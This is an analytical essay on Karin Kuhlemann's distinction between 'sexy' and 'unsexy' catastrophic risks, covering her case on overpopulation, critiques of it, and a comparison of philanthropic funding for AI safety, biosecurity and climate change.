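# Karin Kuhlemann's critique of existential-risk priorities: AI and ecological risks

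## What does Kuhlemann argue, and where does AI fit in?

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and political theorist, introduced a distinction between "sexy" and "unsexy" catastrophic risks. In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, an essay in the journal *Foresight*, Kuhlemann (2018), then a doctoral candidate at University College London, proposed that many dangers usually classed as existential are sexy, that certain others are unsexy, and that humanity neglects the most unsexy danger of all, its own overpopulation. The essay belongs to existential risk studies, the academic field that studies human extinction and global catastrophe. It also bears on how effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, divide their giving between work on AI and work on ecological risk. Ecological risk comes from damage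 to the natural systems people depend on, such as climate change, biodiversity loss and overuse of resources.

The debate distinguishes global catastrophic risks from existential risks. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm to human well-being worldwide, whether or not humanity survives. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) uses a version of this second definition, which *Guest editorial* (Häggström and Rhodes, 2019) takes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Scholars agree less about how much harm counts as severe. According to a footnote in *Extinction of the human species*, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed a threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets it at a tenth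 of the world's population, about 80 times as many deaths. A famine that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe by either threshold, but not an existential one.

### From Gothenburg to print

Kuhlemann presented the argument in September 2017 at a workshop in Gothenburg, Sweden, which opened a two-month research programme on existential risk. Sandberg (2017), who chaired the programme, listed 13 talks, including hers on why certain catastrophic risks are "sexier than others". Four of the other 12 had AI in their titles, so Kuhlemann was speaking to people who spent much of their time on AI, one of the risks in question.

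Kuhlemann spoke again in 2018 at a Cambridge conference run by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The summary published with the recording, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (Kuhlemann, 2019), is blunter than the essay's abstract. According to the summary, sexy risks get more resources and air time, while people neglect unsexy ones, play them down or relabel them as something else. These responses are "not necessarily rational", and unsexy risks "may be far more urgent than some or all sexy risks". The last claim tentatively ranks the risks by urgency, which goes well beyond explaining which ones get attention.

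The essay appeared online on 29 November 2018 and in print on 11 March 2019, in a special issue of ten papers from the Gothenburg programme. The guest editors, Häggström and Rhodes, welcomed the essay and said that three of the other papers dealt specifically with AI.

### Biases, and a doubt about extinction

The essay starts with cognitive biases that distort thinking about global catastrophic risks in general. One source of distortion, named in the title, is creeping normalcy, the acceptance of a large change as normal because it arrives in small steps. Jared Diamond used the phrase in 2005 for environmental changes that societies fail to notice. In the journal *The Ecological Citizen*, Kuhlemann (2018) offered an analogy that fits this idea well. A person's only livelihood is a bank account holding a large deposit of unknown size, and they keep withdrawing more than it earns in interest.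 The account may take so long to run down that they come to believe it never will.

Some invented figures show how the decline speeds up. An account of £1,000 earns 3% a year, and its owner withdraws £40 at the end of each year, only £10 more than the first year's interest. The balance after *n* years is 1,333 − 333 × 1.03ⁿ. After ten years £885 is left, and after 20 years £731. The account is empty in the 47th year, and the last quarter of the original money goes in about seven years. Somebody who judged the habit by its first decade would see little wrong with it. Kuhlemann considers an optimist who counts on interest rates rising, but she answers that the withdrawals remain unsustainable in the meantime and that each year of them leaves less room for a mistake.

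Second, Kuhlemann questions whether existential risks "really are dramatically more pressing" than other global catastrophic risks. The rest of the essay depends on this doubt, because a reader who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than any disaster humanity could survive can accept everything she writes about glamour and still conclude that the glamorous risks matter most. "Pressing" can mean how bad a danger is or how soon one must act, and the Cambridge summary's word, "urgent", suggests the second meaning. Damage already under way may call for action sooner than a worse disaster that may never come. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, can reply that extinction has special moral weight.

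### The typology

The essay's abstract names the two types without defining them. The three paired criteria given here come from a single secondary source, Nathaniel Cooke's summary in a primer on risk research for effective altruists and forecasters.

The first criterion concerns knowledge. A sexy risk belongs clearly to one or a few disciplines. An unsexy risk crosses disciplines, so it is hard to study, explain and fund, and no existing institution can simply take charge of it. The second criterion is onset. A sexy risk sets in within hours or, at most, a few years, while an unsexy risk slowly builds up hidden damage to shared goods, and people's idea of what is normal shifts during that time. The third criterion is the driver. Advanced technology is the cause of a sexy risk, its only cure, or both, which Cooke describes as flattering to human ability. Human behaviour and attitudes drive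 an unsexy risk, so reducing it may require radical social change.

The table applies the criteria to four cases. The disciplines are Cooke's examples, as is the placing of climate change among the unsexy risks.

| Case | Knowledge | Onset | Driver | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Neat: computer science, neuroscience, philosophy | Sudden | Technology, as cause and perhaps as cure | Rivalry between developers is human behaviour |
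| Asteroid strike | Neat: astronomy | Sudden | Technology, as cure only | Nature supplies the cause |
| Pandemic | Neat: epidemiology, pathology, medicine | Weeks to months | Technology, as cure, and as cause if someone engineers the pathogen | Spread depends on how people live, travel and respond to advice |
| Climate change | Messy | Gradual | Behaviour and attitudes | Fossil-fuel technology is a cause, and clean technology a popular cure |

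An asteroid strike is the clearest example of a sexy risk on the first two criteria, but it meets the third only because having a technological solution is enough. By that standard, climate change could also meet it. Philip Cafaro, a philosopher at Colorado State University, describes in The Journal of Population and Sustainability (2026) a camp of "ecomodernists" who expect alternative fuels and efficient farming to solve environmental problems, with solar geoengineering in reserve. To them, climate change is a technological problem. Climate change also has a standing scientific panel and a treaty process, which is more institutional attention than one would expect for an "unsexy" risk.

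AI takeover can change category in the other direction. Cooke remarks elsewhere in the primer that effective altruists have only recently begun to treat the development of artificial general intelligence as a human process that people could slow or stop. On that description, the drivers are competition, investment and political choice, which are all behavioural. Some writers also describe forms of AI risk that build up gradually. How a researcher frames a danger can therefore change its category in Kuhlemann's scheme, even if the danger itself stays the same.

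Risks with mixed causes are harder still to classify. Cooke imagines climate change, inequality and AI-powered misinformation together provoking a group of terrorists to release engineered pathogens, which kill everyone because governments respond badly. An epidemiologist might classify this as a pandemic, even though most of its causes are unsexy. Cooke also suggests that "threats" would have been a better word than "risks" for what Kuhlemann classifies, since risk scholars usually reserve "risk" for the possible harm.

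These problems limit the typology's use, but it still picks out features that often occur together and plausibly affect what people notice. The criteria have no cut-offs, and in the abstract Kuhlemann proposes the link between glamour and attention without mentioning any count of papers, grants or headlines to support it.

### How much of this is about AI?

Neither the essay's abstract nor the summary of the Cambridge talk mentions AI. The only specific risk the abstract names is overpopulation, which is the subject of the last stage of the argument and the conclusion. Cooke cites hostile AI takeover, alongside asteroid strikes, as an example of the type of risk that, in Kuhlemann's view, too much scholarship focuses on. Cooke's summary includes no argument about how likely such a takeover is or how much anyone should spend on it.

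AI appears once in the *Ecological Citizen* article, in a different role, as something that could aggravate a population problem. Kuhlemann mentions increasing concern that it could cause unprecedented unemployment just as growing populations need more jobs.

So anyone who wants to draw conclusions about AI budgets from her typology has to make that argument themselves. They would need to show at least that AI work absorbs attention or money that would otherwise go to unsexy risks, and that these resources would do more good there. Neither claim follows from the observation that one kind of risk is more dramatic.

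### Overpopulation as a "pattern of risking"

Kuhlemann calls overpopulation the "most unsexy and pervasive" of all global catastrophic risks and, according to the abstract, ends with a tentative account of it as a "pattern of risking". The *Ecological Citizen* article suggests what that phrase might mean. There, overpopulation consists of many ordinary choices about family size and consumption, rather than a single event on a particular date. Each choice is almost harmless, but together they make food, water and livelihood crises more likely and expose more people to them.

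In that article, she mainly argues that slowing population growth is no reason for comfort. The percentage growth rate had fallen, but the population was larger, so the world was still adding about 80 million people a year, much as in the late 1970s. She argues that the effect on nature depends on the number of consumers and what they consume, whatever the growth rate, so a stable population is not a goal in itself because it can still be far too large. She expected about 11 billion people towards the end of the century, with growth continuing into the next, and she wanted numbers to fall. She proposed to achieve this through contraception and persuasion, including television and radio dramas that change ideas about family size, and her ideal was the one-child family.

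Kuhlemann relies on a familiar identity, impact = population × affluence × technology. In her account, affluence and technology can either raise or lower impact. A richer society consumes more but can invest in cleaner methods, and a more efficient technology can save a resource or speed up its extraction. Population has a simpler effect, because fewer people have less impact at any given level of affluence and technology.

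Kuhlemann argues that 7 billion people was already too many. As evidence, she writes that about 30% of fish stocks are overfished and another 60% are fished to their limit, and that 1.4 billion people live in areas where groundwater is used faster than it refills. She also writes that wildlife numbers fell by more than half while the human population last doubled. That figure comes from an index that averages changes across monitored animal populations, so it does not mean that half of all wild animals disappeared.

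These facts are good evidence that people are using resources unsustainably. They do not show which factor in the identity should shrink, because reducing any of them reduces the product. Kuhlemann settles the question by defining a population as sustainable only if its members can go on consuming "as they can be realistically expected to consume". Someone who expects diets, energy systems or fishing rules to change will reject her conclusion, even if they accept every number.

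### The projections have moved

Her forecast has held up poorly. In 2018 Kuhlemann could point out that the UN had repeatedly revised its population projections upwards, but the UN has since revised them downwards. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to about 10.2 billion by 2100, which is 700 million lower than the UN expected a decade earlier. It gives an 80% probability of a peak this century, up from about 30% a decade before.

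Other forecasters expect an earlier peak. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author put it in 2056, at 9 billion, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese press report on their August 2026 paper. Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), has extended a set of standard scenarios to 2300. In the central scenario, according to IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), the population peaks around 2080 and falls to about 4.2 billion by 2300. The central path is uncertain, since the other scenarios end anywhere between about 1 billion and more than 15 billion.

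This removes one of her supporting claims, that there is "no end in sight". It also makes the projection she cites of over 16 billion people by 2100, the UN's high-fertility projection at the time, look unlikely. Her central claim survives because it was about population size. KC's central scenario implies about 10 billion people in 2100. If the population then declined at a constant rate, it would return to 7 billion, which she already thought unsustainable, around 2180. The disagreement is now more about whether the population will shrink soon enough to matter, and whether anyone needs to speed up the decline, than about whether it will shrink at all.

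### Does a smaller population mean less warming?

The philosopher Hilary Greaves had raised a difficulty for the climate part of this argument before the Gothenburg workshop, in a CSER lecture on 10 May 2017 that was not about Kuhlemann. CSER's *Overpopulation* (2017) sets out the reasoning she attacked: total emissions equal emissions per person multiplied by population, so more people must mean more climate change. Her July manuscript, *Climate change and optimum population* (Greaves, 2017), narrowed the question to the best number of people to have alive at one time over the next few decades. The published version (Greaves, 2018) called the popular claim "seriously misleading". Multiplying people by emissions per person gives a yearly rate, while eventual warming depends mainly on cumulative emissions, the total over all years.

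A made-up example shows why the difference matters. In one world, ten billion people each emit 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 40 billion tonnes in total. In another, five billion people emit at the same rate, for a total of 20 billion tonnes a year. If both worlds continue until they have emitted 2,000 billion tonnes, because affordable fuel runs out or a treaty caps the total, the larger world gets there in 50 years and the smaller in 100, with roughly the same warming at the end. If clean energy instead replaces fossil fuels everywhere after 50 years, the larger world will have emitted 2,000 billion tonnes and the smaller only 1,000 billion. Population hardly affects the final temperature in the first case but matters a great deal in the second. Greaves allows that a high population may be damaging for reasons connected with climate, but denies that multiplying population by emissions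 per person proves it.

Timing is another reason for doubt. Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues accept that a smaller population would emit less, other things equal, but find the effect on long-run temperature small. Changes in birth rates today take decades to alter population size much, and by then emissions per person should have fallen a long way. By contrast, Cafaro cites a 2012 study which found that following the UN's low population path instead of its medium one would supply 40% of the emissions cuts needed to stay under 2°C. David Samways, the editor of The Journal of Population and Sustainability, concedes in the same issue that cheap solar power has since weakened such estimates, because poor countries may now grow without repeating the fossil-fuel path that earlier projections assumed. He still thinks the delay is a reason to start sooner, and notes that energy is only one source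 of emissions.

### Cafaro's defence of the concept

Cafaro's article, from February 2026, takes over Kuhlemann's point that a stable population need not be a sustainable one, and cites her for it. It then supplies a formal definition. The world is overpopulated if condition 1 or condition 2 holds, and conditions 3 and 4 both hold:

1. People are degrading essential ecosystem services in ways that could seriously harm current and future generations.
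2. People are displacing wild species so thoroughly that they threaten to cause a mass extinction.
3. An unprecedentedly large human population is part of the cause.
4. A smaller population would make it significantly more likely that people avoid the harm.

Cafaro deliberately omits a stricter fourth condition, under which the world would count as overpopulated only if nothing except a smaller population could prevent the damage. He argues that this condition would require people to try every technological fix first, however dangerous. He also complains that work on optimal population, including Greaves's, ends in calls for further study and gives policymakers nothing to act on.

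On climate, this does not refute her objection. Cafaro uses the Kaya identity to show that population helps drive emissions. The identity multiplies population by income per person, energy per unit of income and carbon per unit of energy, and the product is again a yearly rate. He adds that the savings accumulate, since a smaller generation tends to have fewer descendants. That helps if emissions end by a certain date, but much less if they end once they reach a fixed total.

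Cafaro's argument is stronger on biodiversity. Farmland, roads and towns take up space while people are using them, so the number of people alive at one time matters directly, and Greaves's point about cumulative carbon has no obvious counterpart. Cafaro faults most discussions of how many people the planet can support, again including Greaves's, for leaving out other species. Consumption is still a strong rival explanation. Samways cites an estimate that meat and dairy need 50 to 100 times as much land as plant-based alternatives, though he suspects diets may be as hard to change as family size.

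The definition is easy to meet. Population only has to be part of the cause, and a smaller population only has to help, so most large environmental harms would qualify. A parallel definition could show just as easily that the world is over-affluent. Cafaro argues separately that population is the easiest of the three factors to change, because contraception is cheap and most people choose small families when they can. That argument is more useful for deciding where to put money, although fertility is already falling, which leaves less for extra money to achieve. Kuhlemann makes a more ambitious claim than Cafaro, that overpopulation is the most pervasive of all catastrophic risks and is wrongly neglected. To support it, she needs to compare overpopulation with the other risks, and a test for whether the world has too many people doesn't provide that comparison.

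## How much attention and money go to AI, and what would her argument change?

Effective altruist funders and advisers put more into AI than into any other catastrophic risk, and their spending on it has grown quickly since Kuhlemann wrote. Worldwide, however, far more money goes to climate change than to preventing an AI catastrophe, so even if these donors are biased towards AI, society as a whole may not be.

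### The 2021 count

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge, made an early tally of the grants in Open Philanthropy's database. The foundation, started by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had by 1 December 2021 given over $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks. If the categories do not overlap, AI received about 59% of the $332 million total.

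Cremer and Kemp warn that not all the AI grants concern existential risk. If only half of the AI money did, AI's share would fall to 42%, level with biosecurity's. They also list a $55 million grant to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. If that grant was filed under AI in the database, it made up more than a quarter of the AI total.

### The same funder in 2025 and 2026

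Emily Oehlsen, president of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), gave yearly figures in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

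The 2021 figures are running totals over several years, while those for 2024 and 2025 are annual, but the balance has clearly shifted towards AI. AI had received about twice as much as biosecurity by 2021, and it received more than five times as much in both 2024 and 2025. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was about two and a half times the biosecurity budget for 2025.

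Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to Berger (2026) in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so its AI portfolio made up at most about 35% of the total. It has also committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which finds and funds cost-effective health and poverty programmes, as GiveWell announced in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving does not name ecological risk when it lists the subjects its staff write about. The list includes AI safety, biosecurity, global health, the welfare of farmed animals and economic growth, with a catch-all category for anything else.

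Berger writes that total giving grew by more than half in 2025. If we take that growth and the $1 billion as exact, giving outside the AI portfolio also rose, from roughly $500 million to $650 million. Oehlsen names staff time as the main obstacle to doing more, and Berger expects the AI boom itself to produce new donors. Money withheld from AI safety would therefore not automatically go to ecological work. Competition for people may matter more, since a researcher who moves into AI safety has less time to work on soil or fisheries.

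### Where advisers and effective altruists put AI

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, lists 13 pressing problems. At least six concern AI, and climate change comes last. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes the top three as nearly tied: loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics. Neither biodiversity loss nor population is on the list.

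In *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), 80,000 Hours promoted factory farming and moved climate change out of its top category. It judged that climate change was less neglected than other problems, that extreme warming had become less likely, and that extinction from climate change was improbable. AI-enabled power grabs entered near the top of the list in June 2025, according to *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025).

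Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has focused on the transition to artificial general intelligence and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems. It acknowledges that its views on those problems are unlikely to stay current. This is a problem for slow risks, which people can track only by measuring them repeatedly.

80,000 Hours states the assumptions behind its ranking, which include the early arrival of transformative AI, the importance of future generations, a focus on existential risk, and a willingness to back uncertain projects. It thinks that without them AI would stand out less and factory farming and global health would rank higher. Climate change is not among the problems it expects to move up most, so persuading it that extinction has no special importance would not by itself send its readers to work on ecology.

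Coefficient Giving has been 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and 80,000 Hours draws on Coefficient Giving's research and advice. Their agreement about AI is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organizations would be.

Opinion among effective altruists is more mixed. In the 2024 EA Survey, which drew about 1,850 responses on these questions, AI was one of the two highest-rated causes, along with global health and poverty. About 70% of respondents called AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 35% for climate change. Another 38% thought climate change should get only some resources or none. Respondents who were less involved in the movement rated climate change higher, either because becoming more involved changes people's views or because those who care most about the climate go elsewhere.

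Rethink Priorities (2025) reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that community members' rating of climate change rose until about 2020 and then fell to its lowest level in 2024, while AI and animal welfare were the only causes whose ratings rose steadily. But when asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave only about 35% to longtermist causes, a category wider than AI, with 37% going to near-term work for humans and 24% to near-term work for animals.

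### The money for climate change

*Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) found that worldwide climate finance passed $2 trillion in 2024. Its figures for governments, development banks, state-owned companies and other identified public sources add up to about $752 billion. *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (OECD, 2026) reports that rich countries' climate finance for poorer ones exceeded $100 billion for the third year running. That sum includes private investment that public money helped to attract and probably overlaps with the larger total.

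Little of this money resembles a research grant. Households spent about $333 billion of it on things such as electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels. Grants came to only $134 billion, and much of the rest was loans or investments that were expected to earn a return. Climate Policy Initiative (2026), which publishes the series, estimates that the total grew to $2.1 trillion in 2025, although growth has slowed sharply.

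Comparing philanthropic giving is fairer. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024, about 2.1% of all giving. That was 70 to 110 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI that year. If climate giving had stayed at its 2024 level, Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for AI in 2026 would cut the ratio to between 12 and 18. The true gap is smaller because other funders also support AI safety.

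The size of the gap also depends heavily on what one counts. In its guide to ranking problems, 80,000 Hours estimates that climate change gets over ten times as much government and grant money as pandemics, roughly $100 billion against $10 billion. Its problem list puts spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion, one five-hundredth of what climate change gets. Climate change gets more in both comparisons, but pandemic work looks 50 times more neglected, relative to climate, in the second than in the first.

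None of these totals measures research on the worst ecological outcomes. Nearly 95% of mitigation finance goes to energy, transport and buildings, and Abraham and colleagues' breakdown by sector has no category for studies of extreme warming, ecosystem collapse or population. The world could spend heavily on wind farms while few people study how climate change might cause a global famine. Kuhlemann's complaint is more plausible when applied to that research than to climate change in general.

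### From diagnosis to budget

Kuhlemann claims that "sexy" risks get more resources and that the reasons are partly irrational. A funder who wants to act on her argument has to infer the remedies.

Kuhlemann's argument most directly implies that funders should check whether a risk's appeal affects their decisions. They could write down how likely and how severe they think a danger is before they see any proposal about it, then compare those estimates with the grants they make. Coefficient Giving has a particular reason to try this, because it has made its process much faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. A faster process is valuable if AI is advancing quickly, but having fewer approvers leaves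 fewer people to notice a shared preference for one kind of danger.

Kuhlemann blames complexity for part of the neglect. One could infer that funders should pay for work that crosses disciplines. A study of whether drought, soil loss and migration could together cut food supplies on several continents would need hydrologists, agronomists and political scientists, and no single reviewer could judge all of it. Money can help bring disciplines together, as it has in AI safety. Coefficient Giving is paying for mathematicians, policy specialists and research on the economics of AI, so a field that looked neat in 2018 has become messier as it has grown.

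Kuhlemann's argument also draws on creeping normalcy, which suggests judging slow risks by their accumulated damage. Suppose a sudden danger has a 0.1% chance each year of killing 100 million people, or 100,000 expected deaths a year. A slow danger kills 20,000 people in its first year, and its annual toll rises by 20,000 each year. The sudden danger causes five times as many expected deaths in the first year, but over 50 years it causes about 5 million, while the slow one causes 25.5 million. The result would change again if the sudden danger could end humanity and we counted everyone who might have lived later.

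Advisers already do some of this accounting for climate change. In its 2024 update, 80,000 Hours cites a study by R. Daniel Bressler that projects 83 million cumulative excess deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 4.1°C, and 9 million if it stays at 2.4°C. 80,000 Hours still ranked climate change below AI, so better accounting would not necessarily change where money goes. Such accounting might matter more for risks such as groundwater depletion, which may have no comparable estimate of total deaths.

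The remaining step is to treat population as a catastrophic-risk topic. Kuhlemann herself classes overpopulation as a global catastrophic risk, but the case for a research programme or a budget is inferred from her argument. In a modest programme, researchers would vary population size in their models of food, water and conflict. This would cost little, and they would not have to agree that the world has too many people. A large programme to reduce births is harder to justify. Governments and charities already pay for contraception as a health measure, so a funder would have to count that spending before calling the subject neglected.

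### What would show a bias?

Unequal spending alone does not prove that grantmakers are biased toward dramatic risks. An unbiased grantmaker would also spend far more on AI if they thought it was a hundred times more likely than climate change to cause extinction. They might also do so if they thought the two were equally dangerous but believed AI offered better opportunities because it was a smaller field.

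Figures collected by 80,000 Hours allow a rough check. Forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave a 13.68% chance that a pandemic or bioweapon would cut the world's population by a tenth by 2100, and a 2.16% chance that climate change would. Pandemics are the sexier risk by Kuhlemann's criteria, yet they receive about $1 billion a year in philanthropy, against $6–10 billion for climate change. Per unit of estimated probability, donors give roughly 40 to 60 times as much to climate change as to pandemics.

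That is the opposite of what her diagnosis predicts, though two risks are a very small sample. Much climate giving also aims to prevent harms far smaller than the loss of a tenth of humanity. Glamour also doesn't seem to explain 80,000 Hours' list of 13 problems, which omits asteroid strikes, one of the best examples of a sexy risk, but includes factory farming, a matter of habit and diet.

A proper test would ask whether funding follows the three criteria once researchers have allowed for estimated risk. In a simple statistical model,

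log(funding) = a + b₁ log(expected harm) + b₂ tractability + b₃ log(money from others) + c₁ neat + c₂ sudden + c₃ technological + error.

"Tractability" is how much progress extra work would bring, and the last three terms are each risk's scores on Kuhlemann's criteria: a clear disciplinary home, a sudden onset and a technological driver. If the appeal of these traits itself attracts money, the c coefficients should be positive. If they are close to zero, differences in estimated harm and opportunity explain the funding pattern.

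A dozen or so risks are too few to estimate seven coefficients, particularly when the criteria tend to occur together. Individual proposals would give more data, provided that funders released the ones they rejected. A harder problem is that a risk's appeal may inflate estimates of its harm. A grantmaker may judge an AI takeover more probable because they can picture it vividly, and controlling for their estimate would then hide the bias. The estimates should therefore come from people outside the field, although films about AI may have influenced them too.

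Researchers could avoid some of these problems with an experiment in which they give grantmakers short descriptions of invented risks with identical expected deaths, and randomly vary whether each risk strikes suddenly, belongs to one discipline or involves technology. If the sudden, technological versions attracted more money, their appeal would be the likely cause, though the size of the effect in real grantmaking would remain uncertain.

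Two risks from AI can also be compared, which keeps the technology the same. 80,000 Hours ranks loss of control among its top three problems and lists "gradual disempowerment", in which competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to AI, among its emerging ones. This ranking fits Kuhlemann's account. But 80,000 Hours adds that gradual disempowerment could happen quite fast despite its name, and that nobody has a convincing proposal for preventing it. The lack of a convincing proposal is a reason for caution unrelated to glamour. If good proposals appear and funding still does not follow, her explanation will look stronger.

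## Is the priority given to AI a bias or a reasoned choice?

Someone who puts AI first can give reasons unrelated to its glamour. Most of these are general arguments that bear on Kuhlemann's essay without mentioning it. For instance, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) argued for ranking extinction above other disasters 16 years before the essay appeared. The closest thing to a direct reply comes from a co-founder of ALLFED, a group that works on feeding people after a global catastrophe, though it responds to Cooke's summary of Kuhlemann's distinction.

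### Climate change already has money

In a forum discussion of Cooke's primer, a reader asked whether effective altruists should pay more attention to unsexy risks such as climate change. The ALLFED co-founder answered that the movement does relatively little on climate mainly because so much money already comes from elsewhere. The co-founder said a new donor therefore has to find projects with unusual leverage, such as influencing policy or preparing for extreme climate outcomes, and named ALLFED as an example of such preparation, disclosing the connection.

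This is an argument from neglectedness, which means how few resources a problem already receives. It depends on diminishing returns. Suppose the good done by spending *S* on a problem is *I* × *T* × log *S*, where *I* is the problem's importance and *T* its tractability. Each doubling of the budget then does the same amount of good, and

value of an extra dollar = *I* × *T* / *S*.

If climate change gets 100 times as much money as AI safety, importance times tractability (*I* × *T*) must be 100 times as large for climate for an extra dollar to do as much good there. This would be true if climate were ten times as important and ten times as tractable, for example.

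Kuhlemann's best answer is to count only the part of the climate budget that addresses catastrophic outcomes, such as simultaneous crop failures on several continents. If that part is only 1% of the total, it is no larger than the budget for AI safety. A donor who thinks these outcomes are half as important as AI risk, and equally tractable, should then expect an extra dollar to do half as much good there as on AI safety. Using the whole climate budget in the calculation would lower that estimate to one two-hundredth as much.

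The 1% is only an illustration, and the true share is hard to define. Wind farms and heat pumps also make extreme warming less likely, so some of the other 99% should count as spending on catastrophic outcomes. If a tenth of it does, that spending rises to 10.9 times the AI budget, which restores most of the disadvantage.

The growth in AI funding also weakens the argument. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much to AI in 2026 as in 2024, so by the same formula its extra dollar now does about a sixth as much good, unless the danger or the chances of reducing it have grown too. Funders who repeat Bostrom's 2002 argument from neglectedness therefore need newer figures. He complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk, and wrote that a million dollars would transform research on existential risk but make almost no difference if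 spent on world peace.

Overpopulation looks like a better case for Kuhlemann, since according to Cooke the vast majority of scholars in the field do not take it seriously as a catastrophic risk. But a small *S* does not make a problem a priority if money achieves little on it, and population changes slowly. In a 2020 television programme that EarthX (2024) later reposted, Kuhlemann said that if every couple had only one child from then on, there would still be 7 to 8 billion people in 2100. That is probably too high, since the programme's host, Cafaro, had just quoted a UN scenario in which the total reaches 7.3 billion with women having only half a child fewer than expected. Even if the population fell further than she said, the ecological benefit would come late.

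### Why extinction counts for so much

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A global risk is "endurable" if humanity could recover from it or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it would wipe humanity out or permanently cripple it. Only the terminal ones count as existential. He classes moderate global warming and threats to biodiversity as endurable, while stressing that endurable does not mean acceptable. His rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole is to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential disaster.

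The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known comparison that explains the ranking. Imagine one war that kills 99% of 10 billion people and another that kills everyone. The second causes only 100 million more deaths. But suppose the survivors of the first war rebuild, and 10 trillion people live after them. The second war also prevents those lives, and if we count them as losses, it is about 1,000 times worse than the first.

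Bostrom adds the practical point that people have learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an extinction. Kuhlemann has a good reply, because creeping normalcy also interferes with learning. If each generation treats the fish stocks it inherits as normal, it may not notice that there is an error to correct. This is a reason to measure slow damage carefully, but it doesn't weaken Parfit's comparison, since a depleted world with people in it could still recover.

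### How likely are AI and ecological damage to cause extinction?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He estimated the risk at one in ten from AI that is not aligned with human aims, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, and about one in 1,000 each from climate change and other environmental damage. These estimates make an existential catastrophe from AI 100 times as likely as one from climate change. If the two problems were equally tractable, a donor who accepted that ratio and believed climate change received 100 times as much funding would value an extra dollar for AI 10,000 times as highly as one for climate change.

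ÓhÉigeartaigh reviewed the wider literature in 2025 and also found little evidence that ecological damage could kill everyone directly. Research on biodiversity describes serious harm to societies but no clear path to extinction. One survey of that research concluded that civilisation would survive unless something as unlikely as a 90% loss of biodiversity happened. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts older fears that population growth would bring down civilisation with projections that the population will peak. On AI, he cites a survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

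Kuhlemann could object that these figures are mostly opinion. Cooke reports that some scholars regard Ord's numbers as guesses that look more rigorous than they are, and warns that people's judgements shift towards the first number they see, whatever its quality. Ord offers the figures only as a guide to the right order of magnitude. A 2008 survey of experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, close to his total, but it too collected subjective judgements. Experts also differ in which catastrophes they think to include. *What could go wrong?*, part of a continuing literature review on societal collapse, compares lists drawn up by groups with different backgrounds, which sometimes focus on quite different events.

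Doubts about the numbers can also weaken the case for prioritising ecological risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism that Ord's estimates are too high for engineered pandemics and climate change. If Thorstad is right, climate change ranks even further below AI as a risk.

Kuhlemann would have a stronger argument if she said that ecological damage makes other dangers worse. This would fit with Cremer and Kemp's objection to separating direct from indirect risks. In the 2020 programme, she expected soil loss, water scarcity and a hotter climate together to cause suffering, unrest and war. Countries at war might cooperate less on AI or on controlling dangerous pathogens. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives a similar example, in which people recovering from a nuclear war cannot organise a mission to deflect an asteroid.

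Even a small contribution of this kind would matter a great deal. If ecological stress accounted for 5% of Ord's one-in-six total, that would be about 0.8 percentage points of risk, eight times his direct estimate for climate change. Nobody has established the 5% figure, and this would still be much less than AI's share. But if the indirect contribution were that large, a risk that is very unlikely to kill everyone by itself could deserve much more money than its direct probability suggests.

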